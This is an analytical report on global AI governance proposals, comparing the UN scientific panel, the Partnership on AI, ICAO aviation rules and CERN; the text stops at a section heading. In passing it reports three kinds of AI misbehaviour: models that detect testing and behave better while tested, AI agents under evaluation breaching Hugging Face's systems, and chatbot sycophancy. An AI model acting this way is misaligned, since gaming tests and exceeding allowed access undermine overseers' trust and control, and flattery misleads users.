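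### Why the evidence comes late

Research on jobs illustrates the panel's "evidence dilemma", in which evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Bengio said that studies of this kind take one or two years, by which time the technology has moved on. A government that waits for economists to reconcile the two results will therefore learn about the effects of older AI systems on the labour market.

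Safety testing has further problems. Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and government experts mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. Models sometimes do well on a test because the answers were in their training data. Many tests have become too easy to distinguish very capable models from even better ones. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave better during the test than afterwards.

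The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three responses. Evaluators can replace fixed question sheets with realistic tasks, though these cost more to build. Researchers can study a model's internal workings for signs of hidden dangerous behaviour. Developers and regulators can track what systems do after release, partly through reports of accidents and failures. Outsiders need companies' cooperation for much of this work. For instance, they need deeper access than developers usually give to study the inside of a closed model. Scientific consensus through the UN might strengthen the case for such access, but the company, or a government with power over it, would still have to grant it.

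For the meantime, Bengio advised governments to choose policies that would work reasonably well whether progress stalls or speeds up. Ressa said that policy fails when policymakers wait for evidence and also when they act without any, and that some mistakes with AI may be irreversible. Their advice is sensible, but it does little to help a minister decide whether to act this year.

The panel tries to keep up by publishing short briefs between its annual reports. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the first came out on 21 September 2026 and assessed a break-in that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version". Producing a considered assessment within months is quick for a UN body, but Oweke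 notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

### "One promising option"

The panel is more cautious than Finlay about relying on the UN. Its members say it is critical for AI developers, governments and scientists to have places to talk. They list many that already exist, including the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, technical standards bodies, the network of testing institutes and an industry forum. They describe each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and say that more sustained processes are needed. They call a UN platform "one promising option" that would be "complementary to the venues above".

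This supports Finlay's view that existing efforts are too scattered, and the panel agrees with her that a UN platform could include every country. But the panel has in mind a place for discussion, does not rank the UN above the alternatives, and cites no research for the suggestion. Elsewhere it calls the UN "the foremost global forum" for risks of this scale, but acknowledges that this is a starting premise.

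The wording may be mild partly because the panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The panel could hardly have told governments to choose the UN, even if some members privately think governments should. Still, the text doesn't give Finlay enough support for the last step of her argument.

The limits of the mandate were clear at the launch, held the morning after the US government restored access to Anthropic's models. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio repeated that the panel does not make recommendations. Ressa answered that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". That was too hopeful, since the UN says the Dialogue in Geneva "is not a regulatory or enforcement body".

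Before the co-chairs presented their findings, Guterres, who was freer to speak, told governments "do not wait" and warned that without shared rules governments would have less and less say. His message was close to Finlay's argument, but it was political and not one of the panel's findings.

### Funders and conflicts of interest

Guterres also called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" working to close the gap in knowledge about AI, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel's reliance on donors makes "fully" hard to defend. The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute the rest. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder, gave money or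 help in kind. The panel's secretariat writes that the work could not have gone ahead without them.

Tucker and colleagues find it ironic that a report warning about the power of a few rich countries and firms depended on money from three rich governments and a technology-industry fortune. They object that outsiders cannot check whether the donors influenced the findings, because the report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions. They do not claim that such influence occurred. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names does little to meet that standard.

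The critics and their publisher disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the advisory group that proposed the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published both the critics' article and Finlay's, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

The subject came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That is a good reason to look harder at the panel's work, but it is not evidence that anyone altered a finding. Four days earlier, the panel had published its brief on the OpenAI break-in, in which it said that the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity. One would not expect that from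 a body protecting OpenAI. But funders can also influence which subjects a panel takes up, and a single critical brief does not rule that out.

Some members' jobs also raise questions about their independence. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence while four of its members work for large American technology companies, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Ukraine's delegate objected to Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including his position at a state-owned bank, and said they raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest".

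The UN says that members serve as individuals, must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish those disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own experts' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

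The report's short passage on the history of open AI models shows why publishing members' interests would help. It covers Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat, and the panel includes a current employee of Meta, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business and a current employee of Sberbank. There may be nothing wrong with this, since any history of open models would have to mention Llama and Qwen, and the passage also covers projects with no obvious link to the panel. But a reader cannot find out whether those members helped to write it. If the panel published its members' interests and had a rule about when they must step aside, as Tucker and colleagues propose, the question would be easy to answer.

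They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work, and they want the panel clearly separated from its secretariat. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several UN agencies with expertise in AI. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies taking part.

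### A definition without developers

The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 followed the newer wording but said that an AI system is "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design.

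Salvaggio thinks the panel's wording affects who gets the blame. The panel writes that chatbots have developed sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In Salvaggio's view, companies trained chatbots in a way that strengthened this tendency and executives released them, so it is wrong to say the chatbots developed it. A government that follows the panel's wording might try to regulate how chatbots behave and overlook the decisions of the people who sell them.

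This goes too far as a judgement on the whole report. The panel says explicitly that private firms make the important decisions about training and release, and Salvaggio quotes a passage where it names "design and deployment decisions" among the primary drivers of harm. The criticism of the definition itself is more convincing. Lawmakers borrow definitions, as the EU did from the OECD, and are less likely to use a point made elsewhere in a report, such as the bullet point on page 38. Countries without their own AI researchers have the most reason to rely on the panel's definition, and they also have the least power over the companies it leaves out.

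## The Partnership on AI as an example of inclusion

Finlay asks who gets a seat when the G7 meets, and the same question applies to the organisation she runs. PAI has also spent ten years doing much of what she wants the UN to do, though on a small scale. It brings companies together with their critics, gathers evidence and publishes voluntary guidance.

### Founders, partners and board

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded PAI in 2016, according to the timeline in PAI's *Progress Through Partnership*. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* gives a slightly different account, in which companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions established it together, with early grants from those five companies and Apple. The board soon broadened, with Apple's Tom Gruber and six other new members joining in January 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley,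 Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). One was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, who sat beside Macron at Évian nine years later as head of Anthropic.

PAI's 2025 annual report lists about 140 partners. They come from a much wider range of sectors than the guests France invited to lunch. Roughly 25 are companies, and most of the others are advocacy groups, universities, research centres, foundations and media organisations. Three UN agencies and South Korea's AI safety institute are also partners.

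The range of countries is less impressive. PAI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 128 partners in 16 countries, one more than the 15 countries whose leaders France expected at Évian. PAI has added partners since then, but few on the 2025 list are based in the global South. The exceptions include Code for Africa, Data Privacy Brazil and India's Wadhwani AI. Neither Anthropic nor any Chinese developer of frontier models is on the list.

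Any organisation can apply to join, but the board has to approve it. PAI's bylaws split the board's seats equally between companies and nonprofit organisations, so companies hold half the seats even though they are less than a fifth of the partners. A roster in PAI's *Our Team*, which predates the latest changes, includes directors from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the board until Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Jerremy Holland of Apple would succeed him. Jatin Aythora of the BBC has since taken over. Vukosi Marivate, one of the 40 members of the UN panel, joined the board in 2024.

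Directors approve PAI's overall research plan but are not allowed to decide what an individual project concludes. A director from Meta therefore cannot rewrite a paper about Meta's models. The rule does less to prevent the board from steering the organisation away from a subject altogether.

### Where the money comes from

PAI took in $9.0 million in 2024 and spent $8.4 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Contributions made up 93% of the income, and most of the rest was rental income. The tax data do not separate companies from foundations, but the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists 53% of 2025 revenue as corporate and 47% as philanthropic. The previous year's report lists 80% as corporate, 14% as philanthropic and 6% as other, but it gives the same three percentages for the breakdown of PAI's spending. One set may be a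 misprint, so these reports are not enough to conclude that the corporate share fell by a third in a year.

The tax return also shows how much PAI depends on large donors. American charities of its type have to show that they have broad support, and the test discounts whatever any one donor gives above 2% of the charity's total support over five years, which for PAI was about $700,000. PAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports $15.0 million in gifts above that threshold for 2020 to 2024, out of $33.3 million in contributions. Donors above the threshold therefore gave at least 45% of the money, and probably a good deal more, since the $15.0 million leaves out the first $700,000 from each. PAI still passed the test comfortably. The calculation does not identify these donors, so some may be foundations.

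PAI treats its main corporate funding as general operating support, which companies cannot earmark for a project. This resembles the common pool that Tucker and colleagues want for the UN panel's donors. It is a real safeguard, but a company that dislikes PAI's direction can still stop paying. Some corporate money has also had a narrower purpose. In December 2024, PAI and Microsoft announced a fund to support a new group of AI experts.

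### The 2023 guidance on foundation models

On 24 October 2023, shortly before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, PAI released guidance for companies that develop and release foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a great deal of data, on which people can build many different applications. The UN panel cites PAI's guidance in its report.

PAI had prepared it under the name "Shared Protocols". The board consulted experts in AI, civil rights, labour, media and public policy that July, according to PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023). In its press release, Partnership on AI (2023) credits a collaboration between civil society, academia, policy specialists and "tech experts from Meta, Microsoft, and others". Some of the companies the guidance addresses therefore helped to write it. They know best how a model gets from the laboratory to the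 public, but they also have an interest in a standard they already meet.

Anyone could comment on the first version until 15 January 2024. Many commenters wanted PAI to look beyond the original developer, so the expanded *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also covers firms that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. Including hosting services makes sense because they can remove a dangerous model that its developer no longer controls. The wider scope also spreads responsibility across more firms.

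Developers use the guidance through a website, where they enter what their model can do and how they plan to release it and receive a list of recommended practices, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. LatticeFlow AI's *PAI / Foundation Model Deployment*, an entry in a company's catalogue of AI frameworks, describes a grid of capability tiers and four types of release, with baseline and more demanding practices for each combination. A company that keeps a frontier model on its own servers gets a different list from one that lets anyone download a small model. PAI's stated aim was to set out the risks and explain how developers should measure, reduce and disclose them.

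All of this is advice, and PAI cannot inspect a developer or penalise it for ignoring a recommendation. The closest thing to a check is a separate yearly review of what developers publish about their models' effects after release. For the 2026 edition, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of PAI read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 developers were progressing on four practices, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The practices include sharing information on how people use the models, supporting research on their effects on society, and reporting incidents. Readers can use the review to see that a company has published nothing about incidents, but not to tell whether a company that publishes a great deal has left out the worst ones.

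PAI required supporters of its 2023 framework on synthetic media (images, sound and video made or altered with AI) to write a case study of how they had applied it. Eighteen organisations did so, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. They chose their own cases and reported on themselves, but their names and accounts are public, so a journalist can compare the accounts with what the organisations do.

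### The Global AI Progress Hub

The Global AI Progress Hub, the tracker PAI announced in Geneva, extends this kind of self-reporting to the whole field. Organisations will enter their actions, progress and outcomes. A working group from PAI's community and people from outside it will guide the methods of the yearly report that assesses the results.

Finlay told the Geneva meeting that organisations would report against "a very clear framework that serves the public interest". PAI describes the Hub on its website as "organized around PAI's strategic plan". The plan covers 2027 to 2031 and has five priorities, and it emphasises trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. These are reasonable subjects for a nonprofit's plan. But in the same speech Finlay called for a shared baseline of good practice that people would define "inclusively", and one organisation's strategy is hard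 to describe that way, however many partners it consulted.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) names only two early contributors in its announcement. One is BBC StoryWorks, which had already made a video series with PAI. The other is a series on AI for middle powers at New America, an American think tank. Both come from PAI's partner community, and neither builds frontier models. PAI also says that the two initiatives "establish a global standard" for judging whether AI systems are ethical, safe and trustworthy. That claim is premature because the Hub will not open to the public until spring 2027.

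The Hub would be much more valuable if the large developers entered commitments specific enough for others to see whether they had kept them. If they entered only their successes, the Hub would be little more than publicity. The yearly report is supposed to prevent this, but its writers will have to judge organisations that may also fund PAI's work.

### Why Access Now left

Critics of partnerships like PAI argue that they lend companies legitimacy without changing what the companies do. A company appears on a list beside the ACLU and UNICEF as soon as it joins, whether or not it later takes their advice. The advocacy groups get meetings, which require little of the company. If everyone has to agree before the partnership takes a position, a company can block any position that threatens its business.

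The best-known evidence for this criticism comes from Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that joined PAI in 2019 and resigned on 13 October 2020. It joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", as it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, but warned at the time that ethical principles were not enough without binding safeguards.

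Access Now's letter gives two main reasons. Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" within PAI, and Access Now had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society systematically. The partners also disagreed so deeply that their joint work was of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never support one.

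The disagreement over facial recognition shows that PAI was a poor fit for Access Now, not that it was useless. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology while the ACLU and other partners campaigned against it, so the partners could not honestly have reached a consensus. The complaint about company conduct is more serious because PAI exists to change that conduct. However, it is one member's impression after about a year, and Access Now acknowledged that it had learned from the conversations.

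Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). She said that changing industry practice takes a long time, that PAI had run programmes for only two years, and that there were already signs of "incremental choices" by companies. Her examples were weak. She cited a deepfake detection competition in which Facebook and Microsoft had taken part, and work on fairness by companies she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where it could be most useful.

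PAI had taken a stand in another case, but against a government. It opposed an algorithm that the US Bureau of Prisons was using to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic. Lyons also told VentureBeat that PAI had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. The week before, a congressional subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and all four had helped fund PAI in its early years. This does not prove that anyone suppressed the subject, but it is what one would expect if PAI's funding affected its choice of topics.

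PAI has had six more years since Lyons asked for more time. It says that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data-labelling workers in 2022, and that talks among its members inspired an industry coalition that develops technical standards for tracing the origin of media. It also launched a public database of AI failures, which now holds more than 1,000 reports, and American government agencies have repeatedly cited its work. These results are useful, but the account of them is PAI's own, and none required a company to give up a profitable product.

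Some rights groups have stayed as partners, including the ACLU, one of whose lawyers, Esha Bhandari, joined the board in 2024. But Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which a 2020 VentureBeat article named as members, are not on PAI's 2025 list. Their absence does not confirm Access Now's account, since groups leave coalitions for many reasons, including lack of staff time. It does, however, leave PAI with fewer of the partners most likely to press for bans and binding rules.

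### What this means for the essay

None of this refutes Finlay's essay, and the UN panel agrees with her that measurements are missing. Her position is a reason to check which conclusions would suit her funders. Most of those in the essay would, since none of her three proposals would impose a rule on a developer. Yet she also criticises the companies' closeness to political leaders, and in Geneva she called for stronger disclosure by private developers and for precautionary action on the most severe risks. Someone who spoke only for the industry would have been unlikely to volunteer these points.

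PAI's record matters more than Finlay's motives because it bears directly on her argument. A decade of meetings between companies and critics, shared evidence and voluntary guidance has produced better documentation and some changes in practice, but it has not given the people affected by AI a say over what PAI's largest partners build or release. The UN's members, unlike PAI's, are governments, which can pass laws at home. If the UN process achieves more than PAI has, it will probably be because some of those governments use the evidence to make rules that companies must follow.

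## Aviation safety and the International Civil Aviation Organization

Aviation is the only example in Finlay's essay of a dangerous technology that became safe after governments wrote common rules for it. Finlay writes that flying became the safest form of transport "because governments chose to build it together", and that ICAO contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. ICAO plausibly helped, but it is much harder to show that cooperation was the main cause, or that AI is similar enough to aviation for governments to repeat the result.

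### From Chicago to the United Nations

Governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago on 7 December 1944. A provisional organisation worked from June 1945 until ICAO itself came into being on 4 April 1947, according to an ICAO timeline. The UN came into existence on 24 October 1945, as Uniting Aviation's *On International United Nations Day* recounts, and ICAO became one of its agencies on 3 October 1947. Finlay says governments established ICAO, "the UN agency", in 1944, but neither organisation existed then.

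The framework that Finlay admires predates the UN. It came from a conference that the United States called and whose guests it chose. ICAO's *Invitation of the United States of America to the Conference* reproduces the guest list, which covers America's wartime allies and the neutral states of Europe and Asia, but not Germany, Italy, Japan or Argentina. Fifty-two governments came, according to ICAO's *List of Delegates*. Only four were African (Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa), because European powers still ruled most of the continent.

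Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union were invited but did not attend. Time reported that six Soviet delegates had reached Winnipeg before turning back. Moscow said it stayed away because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland would be there. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970. ICAO's origins therefore seem closer to the US-led coalition that the AI executives proposed at Évian than to the UN panel, though ICAO now has 193 member states.

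The Chicago Convention replaced two earlier treaties, signed in Paris in 1919 and Havana in 1928, as well as national rules. Governments therefore already had a quarter of a century's practice at writing aviation rules together.

The Americans had wanted the conference to settle air routes and landing rights as well as technical standards. Governments agreed on the standards but left most commercial rights to separate deals, usually between two countries. ICAO has never decided which airlines may fly where. The reliable access to American AI models that the other G7 leaders wanted from Washington in June 2026 has more in common with landing rights than with safety standards.

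### How a standard becomes national law

According to ICAO's account of the process, the organization manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the convention, and adding a new standard or practice typically takes about two years. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes the early stages. The convention governs the later stages, and PacLII, a database of Pacific law, publishes its full text.

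1. Someone proposes a change. It may be a government, an industry group or the investigators of a crash.
2. Experts from governments and industry work out a draft.
3. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of 19 specialists nominated by states, reviews the draft, sends it to states and industry for comment, and revises it.
4. ICAO's Council, which has 36 member states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote.
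5. The standard takes effect, usually within three months, unless a majority of all member states registers disapproval.
6. Each state writes the standard into its own law. Its own aviation authority then licenses the pilots, certifies the aircraft and inspects the airlines.

ICAO describes its standards as agreed by consensus among all 193 members. Under the treaty, however, 24 states on the Council can adopt a standard, and 97 states would have to object to stop it. Each member has one vote in Council elections, but members must give adequate representation to "the States of chief importance in air transport", to those that provide the most facilities, and to every region. The large aviation countries are therefore assured of seats on the Council.

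Changing that balance is slow. Governments signed amendments in 2016 to enlarge the Council to 40 states and the Commission to 21 members. Ecuador supplied the last of the 128 ratifications needed to bring them into force in June 2026, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026).

A state can also decline to follow a standard. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately but does not need permission. The Council then informs every other state. Allowing exceptions makes it easier to agree on demanding standards, because a state that cannot meet one does not have to block it or leave the organisation.

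The pressure to comply comes mainly from other countries' control of their airspace. States must recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates, but only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. An aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard needs permission from each foreign state it enters. ICAO's Council can also rule on disputes. Member states have promised to close their airspace to any airline that defies a final ruling.

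For about fifty years ICAO had no regular way to check whether governments did what they reported. The United States began assessing foreign regulators in 1992 and limited flights by airlines from countries that failed. ICAO made its own audits mandatory in 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to oversee aviation. In 2025 the average score was 69%, according to ICAO's latest safety data, and the main weaknesses were in fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. ICAO cannot ground an airline over a bad audit, but the United States and the European Union can keep the airline out of their airports.

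### The fall in deaths

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated passenger deaths per boarding, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study* gives their results by period. The right-hand column below converts them into deaths per billion boardings.

| Period | One death per | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
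| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 2,860 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings | 1,330 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings | 127 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings | 73 |

The risk fell by a factor of 39. In 2025 airlines carried about 5 billion passengers, and ICAO counted 387 deaths. At the 1968 to 1977 rate of one death per 350,000 boardings, about 14,300 people would have died. ICAO's total includes people on the ground, unlike the earlier rate, but the difference is far too small to affect the comparison.

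Figures for a single year are much less reliable. The crash of Air India flight 171 accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025. Without it, the rate would have been about 25 deaths per billion passengers instead of 78. Accident rates also vary from year to year. The rate rose from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), then fell to 2.2.

### How much of the fall is due to common rules

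Almost every country belongs to ICAO, so there is no group of outsiders to compare with its members. Barnett and Reig Torra's figures also begin when ICAO was already 21 years old, so they cannot show what changed when the common framework arrived. Their paper measures the trend but does not test explanations for it. Barnett suggests several causes, including technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and rigorous work by bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (which investigates accidents), both of which are US national institutions.

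The manufacturers' data are good evidence that better aircraft made flying safer. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), early jets that have since left service, such as the Boeing 707 and the Comet, had 3.04 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft per million departures. The 737 models that airlines introduced from the late 1990s have had 0.08. But the two groups mostly flew in different decades, so the difference also reflects improvements in training, airports and air traffic control.

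A fairer test is to compare aircraft flying at the same time. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate over the past ten years at 0.04 per million flights for the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. The rate for the previous generation was about three times as high, though both flew under the same ICAO standards. Some of that gap may be due to the airlines, since richer ones tend to fly newer aircraft. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison because it sells the newer aircraft. Both Airbus and Boeing leave Air India 171, a Boeing 787, out of their figures because investigators have not yet settled the cause.

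Safety also varies greatly between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers by safety record. In 2018 to 2022, the death risk per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in the top tier and about 1 in 2.2 million in the bottom tier, which is 36.5 times as high and a little worse than the world average for 1998 to 2007. Sorting countries by their records makes some gap inevitable, but this one is nearly as large as the whole improvement since the 1970s. All these countries have the same ICAO standards available to them, so common rules on paper are not enough to make flying equally safe everywhere.

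A defender of ICAO could take the same gap, with more crashes in countries with weak inspectorates, as a sign that the standards save many lives wherever governments can enforce them. The timing of the audits fits this reading, since the largest improvement between neighbouring periods in the table, almost threefold, came between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, just after ICAO began auditing governments. Airlines were also replacing old jets in those years, so the timing is only suggestive.

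The causes also depend on one another. A collision-avoidance system works best when the other aircraft carries compatible equipment, so somebody has to set a standard for compatibility. Crash investigators in one country can prevent accidents in another if they publish what they find. The convention requires the state where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry and share the findings with the state where the aircraft is registered. Compliance is poor even here. Only about half of investigated accidents get a final report, according to the safety director of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, in Airways' *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026).

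Finlay's claim that ICAO contributed is therefore well supported. ICAO makes a similarly limited claim, crediting its standards "alongside" technological progress. These figures don't show what percentage of the credit belongs to ICAO, and the gap between countries suggests that a competent national regulator matters at least as much as the rules it applies.

### How far AI resembles aviation

In 1944 governments needed access to one another's airspace and airports. An airline flying from New York to Cairo has to cross and land in other countries, so even the United States had a reason to accept common rules. An AI company needs no such access to serve customers in Cairo over the internet. Egypt can block the service, but it mostly loses by doing so, and it has little to offer in return. The order of 12 June showed how one-sided this dependence is. The nearest equivalent to airspace is a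 large market that companies are unwilling to give up, such as the European Union's. But restricting access to a market does not work for a model that its developer lets anyone download, because there is no border at which to stop it.

Governments had a common interest in aviation safety because their citizens flew on foreign airlines. They have a similar interest in AI safety if a model released in one country can help an attacker in another. They have much less of a common interest in preventing mistranslated medical advice in Tigrinya, since it does not harm voters in California.

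Crashes are also easy to notice and flights are easy to count, but accident totals still depend on definitions. For 2025, ICAO counted four fatal accidents, Airbus three and IATA (2026) eight, because they include different kinds of aircraft and flights. All three publish their scope, so readers can work out why the totals differ. For AI, there is no agreement on what counts as an accident or whether to calculate rates per user, conversation or decision. Calculating a rate from the reports in PAI's database of AI failures would also require knowing how many failures went unreported. Victims may never notice many harms, such as a biased rejection of a job application.

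Aviation resembles AI in how few countries approve the main products. Boeing built 14,031 of the 30,660 large commercial jets in service at the end of 2025, by its own count, so the FAA was the lead certifier for almost half the world's fleet. Most other regulators rely heavily on its work. The danger of this became obvious after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China and the European Union were able to ground the aircraft before the FAA did because they controlled their own airspace.

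Most notable AI models come from the United States and China, so a few national regulators could in principle do most of the certifying for AI as well. They would need tests that others trusted, and the UN panel found that such tests are still underdeveloped. They would also have to work faster than ICAO, because a frontier model may be obsolete before a standard that takes two years comes into effect. Aviation can tolerate that wait because an airliner design stays in production for decades.

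### Roads and the UN's vehicle forum

Finlay's other transport comparison is with roads that have no common speed limits or crash tests and no agreed definition of "car". The comparison describes missing measurements well if it is about one country, but it is less successful as an argument for worldwide agreement because countries don't share many of these standards for their roads.

The UN body for vehicle rules is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply one of the forum's regulations accept each other's approvals, so a headlamp or braking system approved in Japan does not need a second approval in Germany. The United States and China are not parties to this agreement. American law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles against national standards instead of seeking government approval before sale. A 1998 agreement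 includes both countries and produces common technical regulations, but governments still have to bring these into national law and need not accept each other's approvals. The forum uses a separate system of vehicle categories for each agreement, so there is no single official definition of a car.

National or local governments set speed limits, and parts of the German motorway network have none. Rich countries nevertheless made driving much safer, largely through their own laws on seat belts, drink-driving and vehicle design. The forum is a more modest example for AI governance than ICAO. Countries could agree on how to run a test and accept each other's results, while each decided what an AI model must achieve before release.

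### Proposals for an ICAO for AI

Finlay uses ICAO as a precedent for a shared scientific foundation, but she does not propose an AI agency with similar functions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization, drawing on ICAO, its maritime counterpart and the Financial Action Task Force. The organization would certify countries, not companies or individual models, by checking whether a government's oversight met international standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

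This plan uses trade restrictions to make up for AI's lack of an equivalent to airspace. The restrictions would give governments a reason to seek certification, much as the threat of exclusion from foreign airports gives them a reason to pass an audit. They would be hard to enforce, however, because customs officers cannot easily tell which AI model helped to design a car part, whereas they can see an aircraft. Many countries would also find it very expensive to refuse products from the United States or China, the two countries whose certification would matter most.

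Politicians and commentators have drawn on similar precedents. Guterres told the Geneva Dialogue that "innovation needs guardrails" and named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy among the technologies people trust most, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). His examples do not all support the case for a global rule-maker, since national or regional regulators approve medicines. In the Brookings article on the G7, Tom Wheeler also notes that national regulators enforced the international capital rules for banks.

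Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main objections to a central body for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Such a body could be slow and brittle, and governments could get stuck with a bad design. It would also have to balance strict rules against wide membership, because strict rules keep countries away. They think a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could still do better than scattered institutions, but that a poor one could be worse than having none.

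ICAO's design addresses some of these problems. Its Council can amend the technical annexes without reopening the treaty, and member states may depart from a standard, which makes membership less burdensome. ICAO also operated without the Soviet Union for 23 years. It would be harder for an AI body to operate without China, because Soviet airliners needed the host country's permission to use a foreign airport, while anyone with suitable computers can download and run a Chinese open model.

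## CERN, the human genome and protein structures as models of open science

Finlay's third proposal, for infrastructure that supports open science, rests on her unqualified claim that "transparency doesn't slow progress." Her evidence is past work on the human genome, climate models and protein structures, along with CERN, which she cites as proof of what nations can do when they choose shared infrastructure "over national competition". The genome and protein cases support a version of the claim. But in both cases scientists were sharing data about nature, while the hardest questions about openness in AI concern a product that people can use to do harm.

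### Who runs CERN

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva where physicists study high-energy proton collisions. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, in 1953. Under the treaty, a new state can join only if every existing member agrees. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, 25 states now belong, all European except Israel, and another 11, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, are associates.

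Each CERN member state has one vote on the Council, which sets policy and adopts the budget. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Their contributions for 2026 total 1.23 billion Swiss francs, and Germany, the United Kingdom and France pay almost half of that, according to CERN's *2026 annual contributions*. Estonia pays 0.17% of the total and has one vote, as Germany does. India pays more than the Czech Republic but has no vote because it is an associate member.

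Only member countries make decisions at CERN, but many more have access to its data. Researchers from over 600 institutes use its facilities, and more than 40 non-member countries, including China and the United States, have cooperation agreements with it. Their funding agencies help pay for the experiments their scientists join. A physicist from Vietnam can therefore work on data from a machine that Vietnam had no say in building.

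Finlay's phrase about national competition is also only partly right. CERN's founders stopped competing with one another in part so that together they could compete with the United States and the Soviet Union. Hoos and Irgens (2026), in *The European Commission is playing with words*, recall that Europe was losing its best scientists to the United States after the war, and that no European country could rival either superpower on its own.

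### The end of cooperation with Russia

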